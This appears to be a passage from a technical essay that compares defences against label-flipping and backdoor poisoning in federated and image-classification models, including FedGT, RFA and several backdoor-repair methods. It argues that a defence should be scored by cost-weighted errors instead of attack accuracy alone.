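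For step 3, the server has 100 labelled images of its own. It uses them to measure each group model's source recall, so it must know which class is under attack. It also reduces part of each model's last layer to a single number. It then clusters the groups with similar values and treats the cluster with the highest recall as clean. A random sample of 100 CIFAR-10 images includes only about ten horses, so one misread horse changes the recall by about 10 points. The tests gave the wrong answer 5.41% of the time on MNIST, 9.16% on CIFAR-10 and 19.53% on ISIC2019, a collection of skin images.

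FedGT gives up some privacy. The server can add and subtract the group models, but any combination still mixes the models of at least four clients. FedGT therefore hides a client among four, whereas full secure aggregation would hide it among 15. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), who include two of FedGT's designers, criticise this reduction in anonymity in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*.

### Two rules for removing suspects

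FedGT has two variants, which differ only in how they choose the clients to remove. Both give each client a score:

L = log [ P(honest, given the test results) / P(malicious, given the test results) ]

A client with a low L is probably malicious. The estimated-count variant estimates the number of attackers from the number of clean groups, since many clean groups suggest few attackers. It then removes that many clients, starting with the lowest L.

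The other variant, FedGT-Δ, removes every client whose L falls below a threshold, so it can remove more clients than the estimated number of attackers. Xhemrishi and colleagues set the threshold in advance by minimising

β × (rate of missed attackers) + (1 − β) × (rate of honest clients removed)

The experiment used β = 0.5, which gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. The researchers note that a higher β would suit a powerful attack, and a lower one would suit clients with unusual but correct data.

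Neither rule can work if every group contains an attacker, because no test then clears anyone. With the grouping in this experiment, that happens in at most 20% of random placements of five attackers, and the experiment included no more than five.

### The rival defence and the set-up

The main rival was RFA, short for robust federated aggregation, which Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019) proposed in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*. RFA replaces the average of the clients' models with their geometric median, the point z that minimises

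sum over all clients of α_k × (distance from z to w_k)

where w_k is client k's model and α_k its weight. In an ordinary average, a model pulls harder the further away it is. In a geometric median, its pull depends only on its weight, so an extreme model has limited influence. The median withstands arbitrary corruption as long as the corrupted clients hold no more than half of the total weight. RFA approximates it through repeated secure averaging and doesn't remove anyone.

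RFA was a natural comparison because it is one of the few defences that work with secure aggregation. The other two were an oracle and plain averaging with no defence. All 15 clients took part in every round, and between zero and five of them flipped labels.

| Dataset | Relabelling | Training rounds | Round of FedGT's test | Runs | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 as 7 | 10 | 1 | 10 | Top-1 accuracy |
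| CIFAR-10 | Horse as deer | 30 | 5 | 5 | Top-1 accuracy |
| ISIC2019 | Melanoma as mole | 40 | 5 | 3 | Balanced accuracy |

Xhemrishi and colleagues divided the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training images evenly and at random among the clients. They divided the skin images by the imaging system that produced them, so those clients differed in both the amount and the kind of data they held. Nearly half of the skin images show moles, while two other classes account for about 1% each, so the researchers used balanced accuracy for this dataset.

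They chose attack accuracy as their primary metric because it matches the attacker's aim. Their secondary metric was overall accuracy, because a successful defence should not make the model less useful in general. They did not specify how much overall accuracy a defence may lose for a given reduction in attack accuracy.

### Horses misread as deer

These are the CIFAR-10 results with five malicious clients. Each figure is a mean over five runs, in per cent, followed by the standard deviation.

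| Defence | Attack accuracy (lower is better) | Top-1 accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38.40 ± 6.48 | 78.12 ± 0.64 |
| RFA | 25.16 ± 3.94 | 79.67 ± 0.37 |
| FedGT, estimated count | 18.62 ± 7.87 | 79.54 ± 0.76 |
| FedGT-Δ | 5.32 ± 1.19 | 76.53 ± 0.47 |
| Oracle | 3.74 ± 0.43 | 80.54 ± 0.11 |

(The text of the paper gives 18.32% for the estimated-count variant, but its table gives 18.62%.)

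FedGT-Δ has by far the lowest attack accuracy of the three real defences. It removed 95% of the excess attack accuracy over the oracle, compared with 57% for the estimated-count variant and 38% for RFA. But it comes last on top-1 accuracy, 1.59 points below no defence. The oracle, which knows who the attackers are, is best on both scores, so the trade-off comes from imperfect detection.

Error counts over the 10,000 test images show how one model can produce both results. With FedGT-Δ, the model misread about 331 fewer of the 1,000 horses as deer than with no defence, which could raise top-1 accuracy by at most 3.3 points. But it also made about 490 more errors of other kinds, so total errors rose by 159.

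Most of those errors probably come from removing honest clients. The oracle also trained without the five attackers' data, a third of the total, yet its accuracy was only 1.12 points lower than when all 15 clients were honest. FedGT-Δ scored another 4 points below the oracle. Under an untargeted attack, in which the five malicious clients moved every label up by one, FedGT-Δ reached 76.79%, almost exactly its score under the targeted attack. The data it discards therefore seem to limit its accuracy, whichever attack it faces. Discarding data was still worthwhile under the untargeted attack, because accuracy without a defence was 49.07%.

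RFA did best of the three defences against the untargeted attack, with 78.52%. Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that changing every label makes the malicious models very different from the honest ones, so the geometric median gives them little weight. Models trained with only horses relabelled presumably differ much less, so they keep more influence.

As a simple, fairly strict test, we can treat one of these gaps as more than chance only if the difference between the two means is larger than the sum of their standard deviations.

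| Comparison, five attackers on CIFAR-10 | Gap (points) | Standard deviations added | Does the gap exceed the spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedGT-Δ below RFA, attack accuracy | 19.84 | 5.13 | Yes |
| FedGT-Δ below estimated count, attack accuracy | 13.30 | 9.06 | Yes |
| Estimated count below RFA, attack accuracy | 6.54 | 11.81 | No |
| FedGT-Δ above oracle, attack accuracy | 1.58 | 1.62 | No |
| FedGT-Δ below no defence, top-1 accuracy | 1.59 | 1.11 | Yes |
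| RFA above no defence, top-1 accuracy | 1.55 | 1.01 | Yes |
| RFA above estimated count, top-1 accuracy | 0.13 | 1.13 | No |

The reversal involving FedGT-Δ passes this test on both scores. The order of RFA and the estimated-count variant is uncertain on both. The estimated-count variant's results also varied greatly between runs, probably because underestimating the number of attackers leaves some of them in the training.

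The two scores conflict less with fewer attackers. FedGT-Δ had lower top-1 accuracy than no defence for every number of attackers, including zero, but the gap exceeded the spread only with two attackers and with five. With three, its attack accuracy was 4.92% and its top-1 accuracy was 79.01%, compared with 17.62% and 80.12% for no defence. Xhemrishi and colleagues describe the loss as a "slight penalty in accuracy" at larger numbers of attackers. That is fair given a 33-point fall in attack accuracy, but they should have mentioned the comparison with no defence.

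With one to five attackers, on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, RFA always had the highest top-1 accuracy of the three defences but never the lowest attack accuracy. On MNIST the differences hardly matter, because the attack was weak. With five attackers, the undefended model misclassified only 3.15% of ones as sevens. FedGT-Δ lowered this to 0.07% and RFA to 0.17%, a difference of about one in a thousand. Their top-1 accuracies were 90.07% and 90.26%, respectively.

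### Melanomas misread as moles

The ranking matters in practice for the skin images, because the error the attackers want is for the model to classify a cancer as harmless. The table compares training with no attackers and with five, in percentages. The figures for five attackers are means over three runs, with standard deviations, and the figures for no attackers come from a single run.

| Defence | Attack accuracy, no attackers | Attack accuracy, five attackers | Balanced accuracy, no attackers | Balanced accuracy, five attackers |
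|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.87 | 38.70 ± 3.57 | 63.29 | 60.30 ± 1.40 |
| RFA | 21.72 | 38.47 ± 3.52 | 64.96 | 61.73 ± 1.15 |
| FedGT, estimated count | 16.09 | 22.66 ± 0.55 | 62.91 | 61.41 ± 0.19 |
| FedGT-Δ | 15.92 | 17.69 ± 0.86 | 60.70 | 54.90 ± 2.85 |
| Oracle | 25.04 | 20.01 ± 1.85 | 63.79 | 61.01 ± 0.40 |

With five attackers, RFA has the highest balanced accuracy, higher even than the oracle's, but it stopped almost none of the attack. Its attack accuracy is only 0.23 points lower than with no defence, a difference much smaller than the spread. A hospital that chose its defence by balanced accuracy would pick RFA and still have a model that classified 38% of melanomas as moles.

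RFA's lead in balanced accuracy is doubtful, because its margins of 0.32 points over the estimated-count variant and 1.43 over no defence are both within the spread. The only clear result on this score is that FedGT-Δ did at least 5.4 points worse than everything else. Attack accuracy separates the defences much better. The estimated-count variant is 15.81 points below RFA, FedGT-Δ is another 4.97 points lower, and both gaps are well outside the spread.

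The estimated-count variant looks like the best compromise here. It cut attack accuracy by 16 points with no measurable loss of balanced accuracy. With one to four attackers, it had the lowest attack accuracy and the highest balanced accuracy of the three defences. The two scores gave different winners only when there were five attackers.

FedGT-Δ had a lower attack accuracy than the oracle, although the gap of 2.32 points is within the spread. Removing honest clients with unusual data can have this effect, and the results without attackers support that explanation. In those runs, both FedGT variants still lowered attack accuracy by almost 10 points, which they can only have done by removing honest clients.

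The test's setup probably encouraged these removals. On the other two datasets, the server first checked whether the groups were similar enough to form a single cluster and, if so, treated them all as clean. Xhemrishi and colleagues switched off this check for the skin images because the clients' data differed so much, so the server had to divide the groups into clusters and label some as contaminated, even when no client was malicious.

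FedGT-Δ's low attack accuracy therefore reflects both resistance to the attack and a general change in how the model treats melanomas. Its attack accuracy rose by only 1.77 points from no attackers to five, compared with 12.83 points for no defence, so it did resist the attack. But its attack accuracy is also 8 points below the undefended model's rate with no attackers, 25.87%, and stopping attackers cannot explain that difference.

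Three runs are few, and they differed in how many of the two clients with especially unusual data were malicious (none, one or both). The standard deviations therefore partly measure how much the identity of the attackers matters. The results without attackers are less certain still, because each comes from a single run. An oracle with no attackers to remove is the same as no defence, yet the two differ by 0.83 points in attack accuracy and 0.50 in balanced accuracy, which gives a rough idea of the variation due to chance.

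### The journal version and later studies

The figures above come from the July 2024 revision of a preprint that Xhemrishi and colleagues first posted in May 2023. The journal version, published in 2025, still uses attack accuracy as the primary metric and adds another defence for comparison, Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates that lie closest to one another. Xhemrishi and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the true number of attackers, which would not be available to a real server. Even so, it performed very poorly on CIFAR-10 and only slightly better than RFA on the skin images. But on MNIST, it had a lower attack accuracy than either FedGT variant when there were at least three attackers.

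The journal version also compares how well the two variants identify attackers, using the average of the missed-attacker and false-alarm rates. Both rates are shares of all 15 clients, so the scores can be converted into numbers of misjudged clients. The estimated-count variant misjudged about 2.6 clients on average on both CIFAR-10 and the skin images, while FedGT-Δ misjudged about 4.1 on CIFAR-10 and 5.9 on the skin images. Xhemrishi and colleagues prefer the estimated-count variant by this measure, although FedGT-Δ has the lower attack accuracy with five attackers on every dataset. The measure weights missed attackers and expelled honest clients equally, but their effects on the model can be very different.

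In another experiment, the CIFAR-10 clients had uneven mixtures of classes. With one attacker, FedGT-Δ came very close to the oracle on attack accuracy but had the lowest top-1 accuracy, and Xhemrishi and colleagues judged the estimated-count variant best overall. With three or five attackers, FedGT-Δ again had the lowest attack accuracy of the real defences, and this time they considered its effect on top-1 accuracy negligible and judged it best. In the one-attacker case they went against their own primary metric, so they were weighing the two scores without stating the weights.

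Xhemrishi and colleagues came closer to stating a reason in an experiment with a different attack, in which malicious clients chose new false labels for the source class in every round. Because there was no fixed target class, the primary metric was source recall. On the skin images, FedGT-Δ had higher melanoma recall than the oracle but lower balanced accuracy. They justified putting recall first by saying that melanoma is a serious disease. This reason is based on the harm an error causes, whereas their original reason for using attack accuracy was based on the attacker's aim.

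Neither version shows whether the trade-off persists with more clients. In an experiment with 30 clients, six of them malicious, FedGT-Δ came very close to the oracle on attack accuracy and beat RFA. The paper plots only attack accuracy for that attack, so readers can't tell whether there was any collateral loss.

Later work has tested FedGT's detection but not repeated this comparison. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) used 15 clients and an untargeted attack, and measured detection by F1, with attackers as the positive class. With five attackers, the original single-round FedGT scored 0.58 on CIFAR-10 with evenly divided data and 0.44 on the skin images. A defence that caught all five attackers but also expelled seven of the ten honest clients would score 0.59. Testing in every round raised FedGT's scores to 0.96 and 0.61, which suggests that much of the collateral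 loss on evenly divided data might be avoidable. But repeated testing could weaken privacy, because a client's model changes little between late rounds and the server could combine results from different groupings.

*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) studies targeted label flipping. It compares its defence with FLAME, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, but not with RFA or FedGT. Its main result is a gain of 43% to 65% in accuracy on the targeted class.

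## Should a defence be scored by what the attacker wanted?

Xhemrishi and colleagues ranked defences mainly by attack accuracy because it measures what their attackers wanted. Written out in full, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A defence exists to defeat the attacker's aim.
2. The aim of a targeted attack is the attacked error.
3. The rate of attacked errors therefore measures how good the defence is.

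### From the attacker's aim to a score

The first premise reflects ordinary practice in security research. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise researchers testing defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters to fool a finished model, to give every defence a threat model. This is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, they argue, the claim that a defence works is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Attack accuracy fits this advice well, because an experiment can refute the claim that a defence stops the model from mistaking horses for deer. Carlini and colleagues also note that defenders in malware detection may care about only one kind of error, malicious programs that the model classifies as benign.

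Taken literally, though, the first premise is false. According to Abad and colleagues, a backdoor attacker wants the model to perform well on clean inputs and to respond to the trigger. Attackers who flip labels also try to preserve the model's other predictions. The defender wants the model to perform well on clean inputs too, so a defence that ruined the model would defeat all of the attacker's aims without helping anyone. The premise has to be narrower: a defence exists to prevent the harm that the attacker wants to cause.

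Attack accuracy is less useful the less the attacker's aim matches the harm. For skin images, the match is imperfect because moles are not the only harmless diagnosis among the eight in the ISIC2019 collection. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) reports that 10% of the training images show benign keratoses and 1% show dermatofibromas, both harmless growths. Suppose an attacker wants melanomas misread as moles, and a defence makes the model misread them as benign keratoses instead. Attack accuracy falls to zero, but the same patients still have an undiagnosed cancer, and source recall does not improve. A hospital would do better to count every melanoma that receives a harmless diagnosis.

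The conclusion also depends on which attack the tester runs. A low attack accuracy shows that one attack failed, but a better one might have succeeded. Carlini and colleagues call tests against attackers who have not adapted to the defence "of very limited utility". Only about 58% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed had faced an adaptive attacker. Even a real success may not last. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* cites two studies from 2024 in which backdoors returned after a repair had lowered ASR. These are reasons to run better tests rather than change the metric, because a weak attack makes top-1 accuracy look good too.

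### A defence that never predicts the target class

A model that never predicts the target class has an attack accuracy of zero. Anyone who knows the target class can build such a model by removing that class from the outputs, so that the model gives its next-highest class instead. This trivial defence doesn't require identifying any malicious clients.

For example, a model might be tested on ten classes with 1,000 images each. After an attack, it labels every horse as a deer, with "horse" ranked second, and labels all other images correctly.

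| Model | Horses correct | Deer correct | Attack accuracy | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 0 | 1,000 | 100% | 90% |
| Poisoned, with "deer" deleted | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 90% |

The trivial defence has a perfect attack accuracy, but all it has done is replace one useless class with another.

Deleting "deer" from the model's possible predictions would also have given the best attack accuracy in the FedGT experiment: 0%, compared with 5.32% for FedGT-Δ and 3.74% for the oracle. With five attackers and no defence, top-1 accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.12%. The deletion changes only the predictions that were "deer", so the model would get at most 1,000 more images wrong (the real deer, a tenth of the test set), and its top-1 accuracy would be at least 68.12%.

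The damage is much greater when the target class is common. Moles make up 48.7% of the skin images that Xhemrishi and colleagues used, so a model that never predicts "mole" would have a top-1 accuracy of at most about 51%. In the ISIC 2020 collection, where 97.6% of the training images show moles, the limit would be 2.4%. Attack accuracy is zero in both cases. Balanced accuracy shows little of this damage, because losing one class out of eight lowers it by at most 12.5 points, however many patients have moles. With only two classes, as in malware detection, the trivial defence flags every program as malicious.

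A defence can come close to such a filter by accident. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing*, Hsieh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried to remove backdoors from finished models. They ran a few images with the trigger through the model, recorded how strongly each of the later layers responded, and rescaled the weights in those layers to weaken the strongest responses. On CIFAR-10, this reduced ASR from 94.53% to 0%, while overall accuracy fell only from 70.5% to 65.49%. However, accuracy on the target class was also 0%, so the edit had removed the model's ability to recognise that class along with the backdoor.

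Hsieh and colleagues noticed the problem and added a repair step, which briefly trains the edited model on a small set of images with and without the trigger. Target-class accuracy recovered to 42.07%, but ASR rose to 9.79% and overall accuracy fell to 59.87%. A tester who looked only at ASR and overall accuracy would choose the unrepaired model, although it cannot recognise one of its ten classes.

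Hsieh and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested the editing step on five datasets, both with and without knowledge of the trigger. In nine of the ten cases, ASR fell below 1% and target-class accuracy fell below 4%. The exception was MNIST without knowledge of the trigger, where target-class accuracy was 59.19% but ASR was still 66.81%. On another ten-class dataset, CINIC-10, the repair step left a model with exactly 10% accuracy and an ASR of 0%, which a model could also get by giving the same wrong answer to every triggered image.

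The usual reply is to keep a second score for utility, as Xhemrishi and colleagues did with overall accuracy. This exposes the most obvious failures, such as a skin model that is wrong about every mole. But adding a second score means accepting that attack accuracy alone cannot measure how good a defence is. The second score is based on what users need, which is not part of the argument from the attacker's aim.

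Calling attack accuracy "primary" does not solve the problem either. If a tester ranked defences by attack accuracy and used top-1 accuracy only to break ties, the trivial defence would still beat the oracle, with an attack accuracy of 0% against the oracle's 3.74%. A large enough loss of utility must outweigh a lower attack accuracy, and the argument does not establish how large.

### Losses that overall accuracy hides

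Even a defence that doesn't harm the target class can damage others. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song and colleagues tested six methods of repairing backdoored models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Besides the patch-based BadNets attack, they used WaNet, which warps the image slightly, and Input-Aware, which generates a different trigger for each image. For each method, they used only ASR and overall accuracy to choose which version of the repaired model to keep, so any damage they found afterwards was in models that had passed the usual tests.

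They measured the damage by comparing each class before and after the repair. If A_c is the model's accuracy on clean images of class c, the preservation loss for that class is

D_c = max(0, A_c before repair − A_c after repair)

A class that improves has a loss of zero, so gains in one class cannot cancel losses in another. Song and colleagues summarise the losses in two ways:

- Worst-class preservation loss is the largest D_c.
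- Tail preservation loss is the average D_c over the worst-affected fifth of the classes, which means two classes out of ten or 20 out of 100.

(The tail can be a different fraction, but they use a fifth in their main results. The general formula also covers cases where a fifth is not a whole number of classes, such as GTSRB.)

The tail loss shows how far the damage extends beyond the worst class. With ten classes, losses of 30, 0, 0 and so on have the same worst-class loss as losses of 30, 28, 26, 24 and so on, but the tail loss is 15 points in the first case and 29 in the second.

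One of the clearest examples is D3, a method that pushes the model's weights away from their backdoored values. Against Input-Aware on CIFAR-100, it reduced ASR to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but in each of three runs, one class lost between 24 and 26 points. The tail loss was 11.13 points, so the 20 worst-affected classes lost about 223 correct predictions in total. The model gained 72 overall, so other classes must have gained at least 295. The target class lost only 1 point, so checking it separately would not have revealed these losses.

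For BadNets on CIFAR-100, the ranking changes with the choice of score. Before repair, the model had an ASR of 88.93% and an overall accuracy of 66.39%. Losses and changes below are in percentage points.

| Repair method | ASR | Change in top-1 accuracy | Tail loss | Worst-class loss | Loss in target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.81% | −0.58 | 7.05 | 13.67 | 2.00 |
| Fine-Pruning | 3.74% | −0.55 | 6.53 | 16.00 | 3.33 |
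| NAD | 0.94% | −8.98 | 21.98 | 30.33 | 4.00 |
| ANP | 5.73% | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 | 52.00 |
| I-BAU | 0.77% | −4.60 | 17.25 | 29.00 | 8.00 |
| D3 | 2.06% | −7.72 | 18.22 | 29.67 | 2.33 |

I-BAU has the lowest ASR, Fine-Pruning the smallest fall in top-1 accuracy, and fine-tuning the smallest worst-class loss. ANP, which removes neurons that small disturbances easily affect, ranks third on top-1 accuracy but has by far the largest loss in a single class. In every run, that class was the attacker's target, so ANP had moved partway towards the trivial defence. The target class makes up 1% of the test set, so its 52-point loss accounts for only 0.52 points of the fall in top-1 accuracy.

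A safeguard for the target class alone, like the one Hsieh and colleagues added, would miss most of the damage. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method with usable results, the target class was not the worst affected in any run. For WaNet on the traffic signs, no repair harmed the target class, but each one lowered some other class by between 5 and 16 points.

Some worst-class losses may be due to chance, because each class in CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images. If a repair changed the results for 20 random images in every class, and each was equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the unluckiest of the 100 classes would lose about 11 points on average, and the unluckiest 20 classes would lose an average of about 6 points each. The losses for Fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning in the table are not far above those levels, so these methods may not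 have harmed any particular class much. Losses of 25 or 52 points are far too large for this explanation.

Preservation loss also needs a different baseline for label flipping. Song and colleagues compare the repaired model with the attacked one, which is reasonable for a backdoor because backdoors have little effect on clean images. But label flipping can raise recall on the target class, as it did when attackers relabelled dogs as cats. A perfect defence would undo that gain, which the formula would count as a loss. A clean model or an oracle would be a fairer baseline.

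These results weaken the reply to the trivial defence. Top-1 accuracy dilutes a defence's damage to one class just as it dilutes an attack's, and balanced accuracy has the same problem. On the traffic signs, balanced accuracy stayed level or rose in 14 of 16 cases, but all 14 had some tail loss. When the I-BAU defence was used against the Input-Aware attack, balanced accuracy rose by 0.14 points while one class lost 25.19 points. A defence could therefore prevent the attacked error, ruin an unrelated class and still score well on both attack accuracy and top-1 accuracy. Testers need results for individual classes to detect this damage.

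### The cost when nobody attacks

A defence usually runs whether or not there is an attack. Operators cannot switch it on only for poisoned training, because finding out whether training is poisoned is much of the problem. If attacks are rare, a defence affects users mostly through what it does to clean training.

Much of the literature leaves this cost out. Among the 183 papers in the survey by Abad and colleagues, these shares report each score:

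| Venue | Report ASR | Report accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AI conferences | about 65% | about 48% |
| Security conferences | about 80% | about 39% |

Part of the gap may be legitimate, because a method that only detects a backdoor does not alter the model and so has no effect on accuracy to report. But most of the papers also omit what happens when a defence runs without an attack, although more recent ones report it more often. Abad and colleagues recommend that every paper report this, including the accuracy of the defended model. Xhemrishi and colleagues reported that, with no attackers on CIFAR-10, FedGT-Δ lowered top-1 accuracy by 0.43 points, less than the variation between runs.

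Other defences reduce accuracy far more. Abad and colleagues ran 13 of them on clean CIFAR-100 training data. Without a defence, the four types of model they used had an average accuracy of 79.9%. Eleven of the 13 defences each lowered that average by at least 8 points. The table gives the results for six defences, without an attack and with 0.5% of the training data poisoned.

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, 0.5% poisoned | ASR, 0.5% poisoned |
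|---|---|---|---|
| AIBD | 3.6% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 39.4% | 24.6% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 65.1% | 32.0% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 64.6% | 34.3% |
| BadExpert | 82.4% | 81.0% | 66.8% |

AIBD reduces the attack success rate (ASR) to zero, but its accuracy is close to the 1% expected from guessing. BadExpert preserves accuracy but fails to stop most of the attack. Across the 12 defences with both figures at this poisoning rate, the rank correlation between accuracy and ASR is about 0.76, so defences that kept more accuracy also tended to let more of the attack through. Ranking them from best to worst by ASR would largely reverse their ranking by accuracy.

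Accuracy fell further in some of the harder tests. Against Narcissus, an attack that leaves the training labels correct, AIBD and Metasift achieved the lowest ASRs, but accuracy on clean inputs fell to single digits. Abad and colleagues conclude that the defences achieved the low ASR by damaging the model itself.

These figures probably make some defences look worse than they are. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that tuning could have improved the results. Some runs also failed, so the averages may not all cover the same models. Performance also varied greatly between datasets. Metasift's results on CIFAR-100 were poor enough to reject it, but on ImageNet-1K, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, it had an accuracy of 70.9% without an attack, about the same as undefended models, and kept ASR close to zero at low poisoning rates.

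ASR is of little use for judging a defence once the model has collapsed, because a ruined model can also have a high ASR. On ImageNet-1K, NAD reduced accuracy to 0.1%, no better than guessing, yet ASR was 50% even without any poisoned data. Some of the ruined models likely gave the same answer to every image, and in about half of the runs that answer happened to be the target class.

### The case for putting the whole model first

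One argument for top-1 accuracy is that people use a model for all its classes, and most of their inputs have nothing to do with the attacker. A targeted attack is designed to leave those inputs alone, but a defence can affect any of them in every training run, even when there is no attacker. A defence that damages the model may therefore do more harm than an attack that leaves it useful.

The numbers can support this view. In the strongest attack by Tolpegin and colleagues described earlier, the model could no longer recognise any dogs, but top-1 accuracy fell by only 3.9 points. In the tests on clean CIFAR-100 data, 11 defences lowered top-1 accuracy by at least twice as much. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but someone who cared equally about every prediction could reasonably prefer the poisoned model to many of the defended ones. Carlini and colleagues accept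 the same reasoning for adversarial examples. If an attack is very unlikely and its errors do little harm, they say, any loss of accuracy on clean inputs may be unacceptable.

The argument assumes that errors the attacker wanted are no worse than other errors, and that they are as common in use as in the test set. The second assumption is doubtful for malware. One kind of malicious program may make up only 1% of a test set, but once its author learns that the model doesn't detect it, they can send out as many copies as they like. Someone who poisons a skin-cancer model can't control which patients come to the clinic, so the case for attack accuracy there depends on how much worse it is to miss a melanoma than to make some other mistake.

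## How the cost of an error changes the ranking

Cost-sensitive learning is used when some errors do more harm than others. It assigns a cost to each kind of error and prefers the classifier with the lowest total. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the basic rule for a single prediction, which is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each class. A bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost far more than refusing a legitimate one. Elkan also gives wasted time and the severity of an illness as examples of costs.

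### The cost ratio

The same approach can rank defences. Let an ordinary error cost 1 and an attacked error cost w, the cost ratio. Then:

total cost = w × (attacked errors) + (all other errors)

At w = 1, every error counts the same, so the ranking matches the ranking by top-1 accuracy. As w grows, attacked errors make up more of the total, and the ranking approaches the ranking by attack accuracy. Choosing between the two scores therefore means choosing how heavily to weight attacked errors.

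Suppose that one defence lets through fewer attacked errors than its rival but makes more errors overall. The two have equal costs when

w = 1 + (extra errors overall) / (attacked errors avoided)

or, in terms of the published scores,

w = 1 + (top-1 accuracy lost) / (p × reduction in attack accuracy)

where p is the source class's share of the test set. Above this break-even value, the defence with fewer attacked errors is better. The break-even value is higher for a rare source class, because each point of attack accuracy then represents fewer images.

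### Horses and deer

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 of them horses. With five malicious clients and no defence, Xhemrishi and colleagues measured an attack accuracy of 38.40% and a top-1 accuracy of 78.12%, or 384 targeted errors and 1,804 other errors. The table gives both counts for each defence and the total cost at four values of w.

| Defence | Attacked errors | Other errors | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 5 | w = 10 |
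|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 384 | 1,804 | 2,188 | 2,572 | 3,724 | 5,644 |
| RFA | 252 | 1,781 | 2,033 | 2,285 | 3,039 | 4,297 |
| FedGT, estimated count | 186 | 1,860 | 2,046 | 2,232 | 2,791 | 3,722 |
| FedGT-Δ | 53 | 2,294 | 2,347 | 2,400 | 2,560 | 2,826 |
| Oracle | 37 | 1,909 | 1,946 | 1,983 | 2,096 | 2,283 |

Of the three real defences, RFA ranks first up to a w of about 1.2, the estimated-count variant from there to about 3.3, and FedGT-Δ beyond that. Raising w from 1 to only about 3.3 moves FedGT-Δ from last place to first.

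These values depend on averages over five runs. The ranges below are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published standard deviations.

| Comparison | Break-even w | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated count overtakes RFA | 1.2 | Too uncertain to give |
| FedGT-Δ overtakes no defence | 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| FedGT-Δ overtakes RFA | 2.6 | 2.2 to 3.0 |
| FedGT-Δ overtakes estimated count | 3.3 | 2.3 to 6.0 |

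The calculation treats the two scores as independent, which they probably aren't, so the true ranges are likely wider. Even so, FedGT-Δ looks like the best choice for anyone who sets w well above 6, and a poor one for anyone who sets it below 2.

FedGT-Δ is harder to justify against weaker attacks. With one malicious client, it beats having no defence only if w is above about 8.9. This threshold falls to 6.2 with two malicious clients, 1.9 with three and 1.3 with four. A weak attack causes few errors for a defence to prevent, but removing honest clients still does damage. With three malicious clients, the estimated-count variant did better than FedGT-Δ on both scores, so it would rank higher at any value of w.

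### Melanomas and moles

For the skin images, Xhemrishi and colleagues reported balanced accuracy, which gives the eight classes equal weight. The equivalent is a test set with 1,000 images in each class. With five malicious clients, the errors would be:

| Defence | Attacked errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 387 | 2,789 |
| RFA | 385 | 2,677 |
| FedGT, estimated count | 227 | 2,861 |
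| FedGT-Δ | 177 | 3,431 |

The estimated-count variant overtakes RFA at a w of about 1.2 and remains best until about 11.5, where FedGT-Δ overtakes it. FedGT-Δ makes only 50 fewer attacked errors than the estimated-count variant, but 570 more errors of other kinds. The second break-even point could lie anywhere from about 6 to 18, and even this range understates the uncertainty because it is based on only three runs.

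Equal class weights also change the meaning of w. The public ISIC2019 images include 12,875 moles, 4,522 melanomas and 239 dermatofibromas, according to Zhuang, Chen and Chang (2020), whose *CS-AF* method combines skin-lesion classifiers. If each class has the same total weight, one melanoma counts as much as 2.8 moles before w is applied. A w of 11.5 therefore makes a melanoma misread as a mole count about 33 times as much as a misread mole. For the same reason, balanced accuracy counts one misread dermatofibroma, a harmless growth, as much as 19 misread melanomas.

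### The probability of an attack

The calculations so far assume that an attack takes place. If q is the probability of an attack, then:

expected cost = q × (cost with an attack) + (1 − q) × (cost without one)

For CIFAR-10 at w = 10, the costs are:

| Defence | Cost without an attack | Cost with five malicious clients |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2,203 | 5,644 |
| RFA | 2,153 | 4,297 |
| FedGT, estimated count | 2,222 | 3,722 |
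| FedGT-Δ | 2,262 | 2,826 |

FedGT-Δ adds 59 to the cost when nobody attacks and reduces it by 2,818 when five clients attack. It is better than no defence if q is above 59 / (59 + 2,818), or about 2%. However, the 59 comes from differences smaller than the variation between runs, so the true threshold could be anywhere from zero to about 5%.

RFA is harder to beat than no defence, because its cost is lower both with and without an attack. FedGT-Δ beats RFA only if q is above about 7%. At w = 2, FedGT-Δ beats no defence only if q is above about 21%, and it never beats RFA. These values of q are probabilities of a severe attack, in which a third of the clients are malicious. An operator who mainly expects one malicious client among 15 should use the costs for that case instead.

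On the skin images, the estimated-count variant is cheaper than no defence even without an attack, once w exceeds about 1.3, because its model misreads fewer melanomas as moles. But an operator can reduce that error without removing any clients, by applying Elkan's rule to the model's predictions. If a melanoma misread as a mole costs w and every other error costs 1, then "mole" is a cheaper answer than "melanoma" only when

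P(mole) > w × P(melanoma)

At w = 10, the model should answer "mole" only if that is more than ten times as probable as melanoma.

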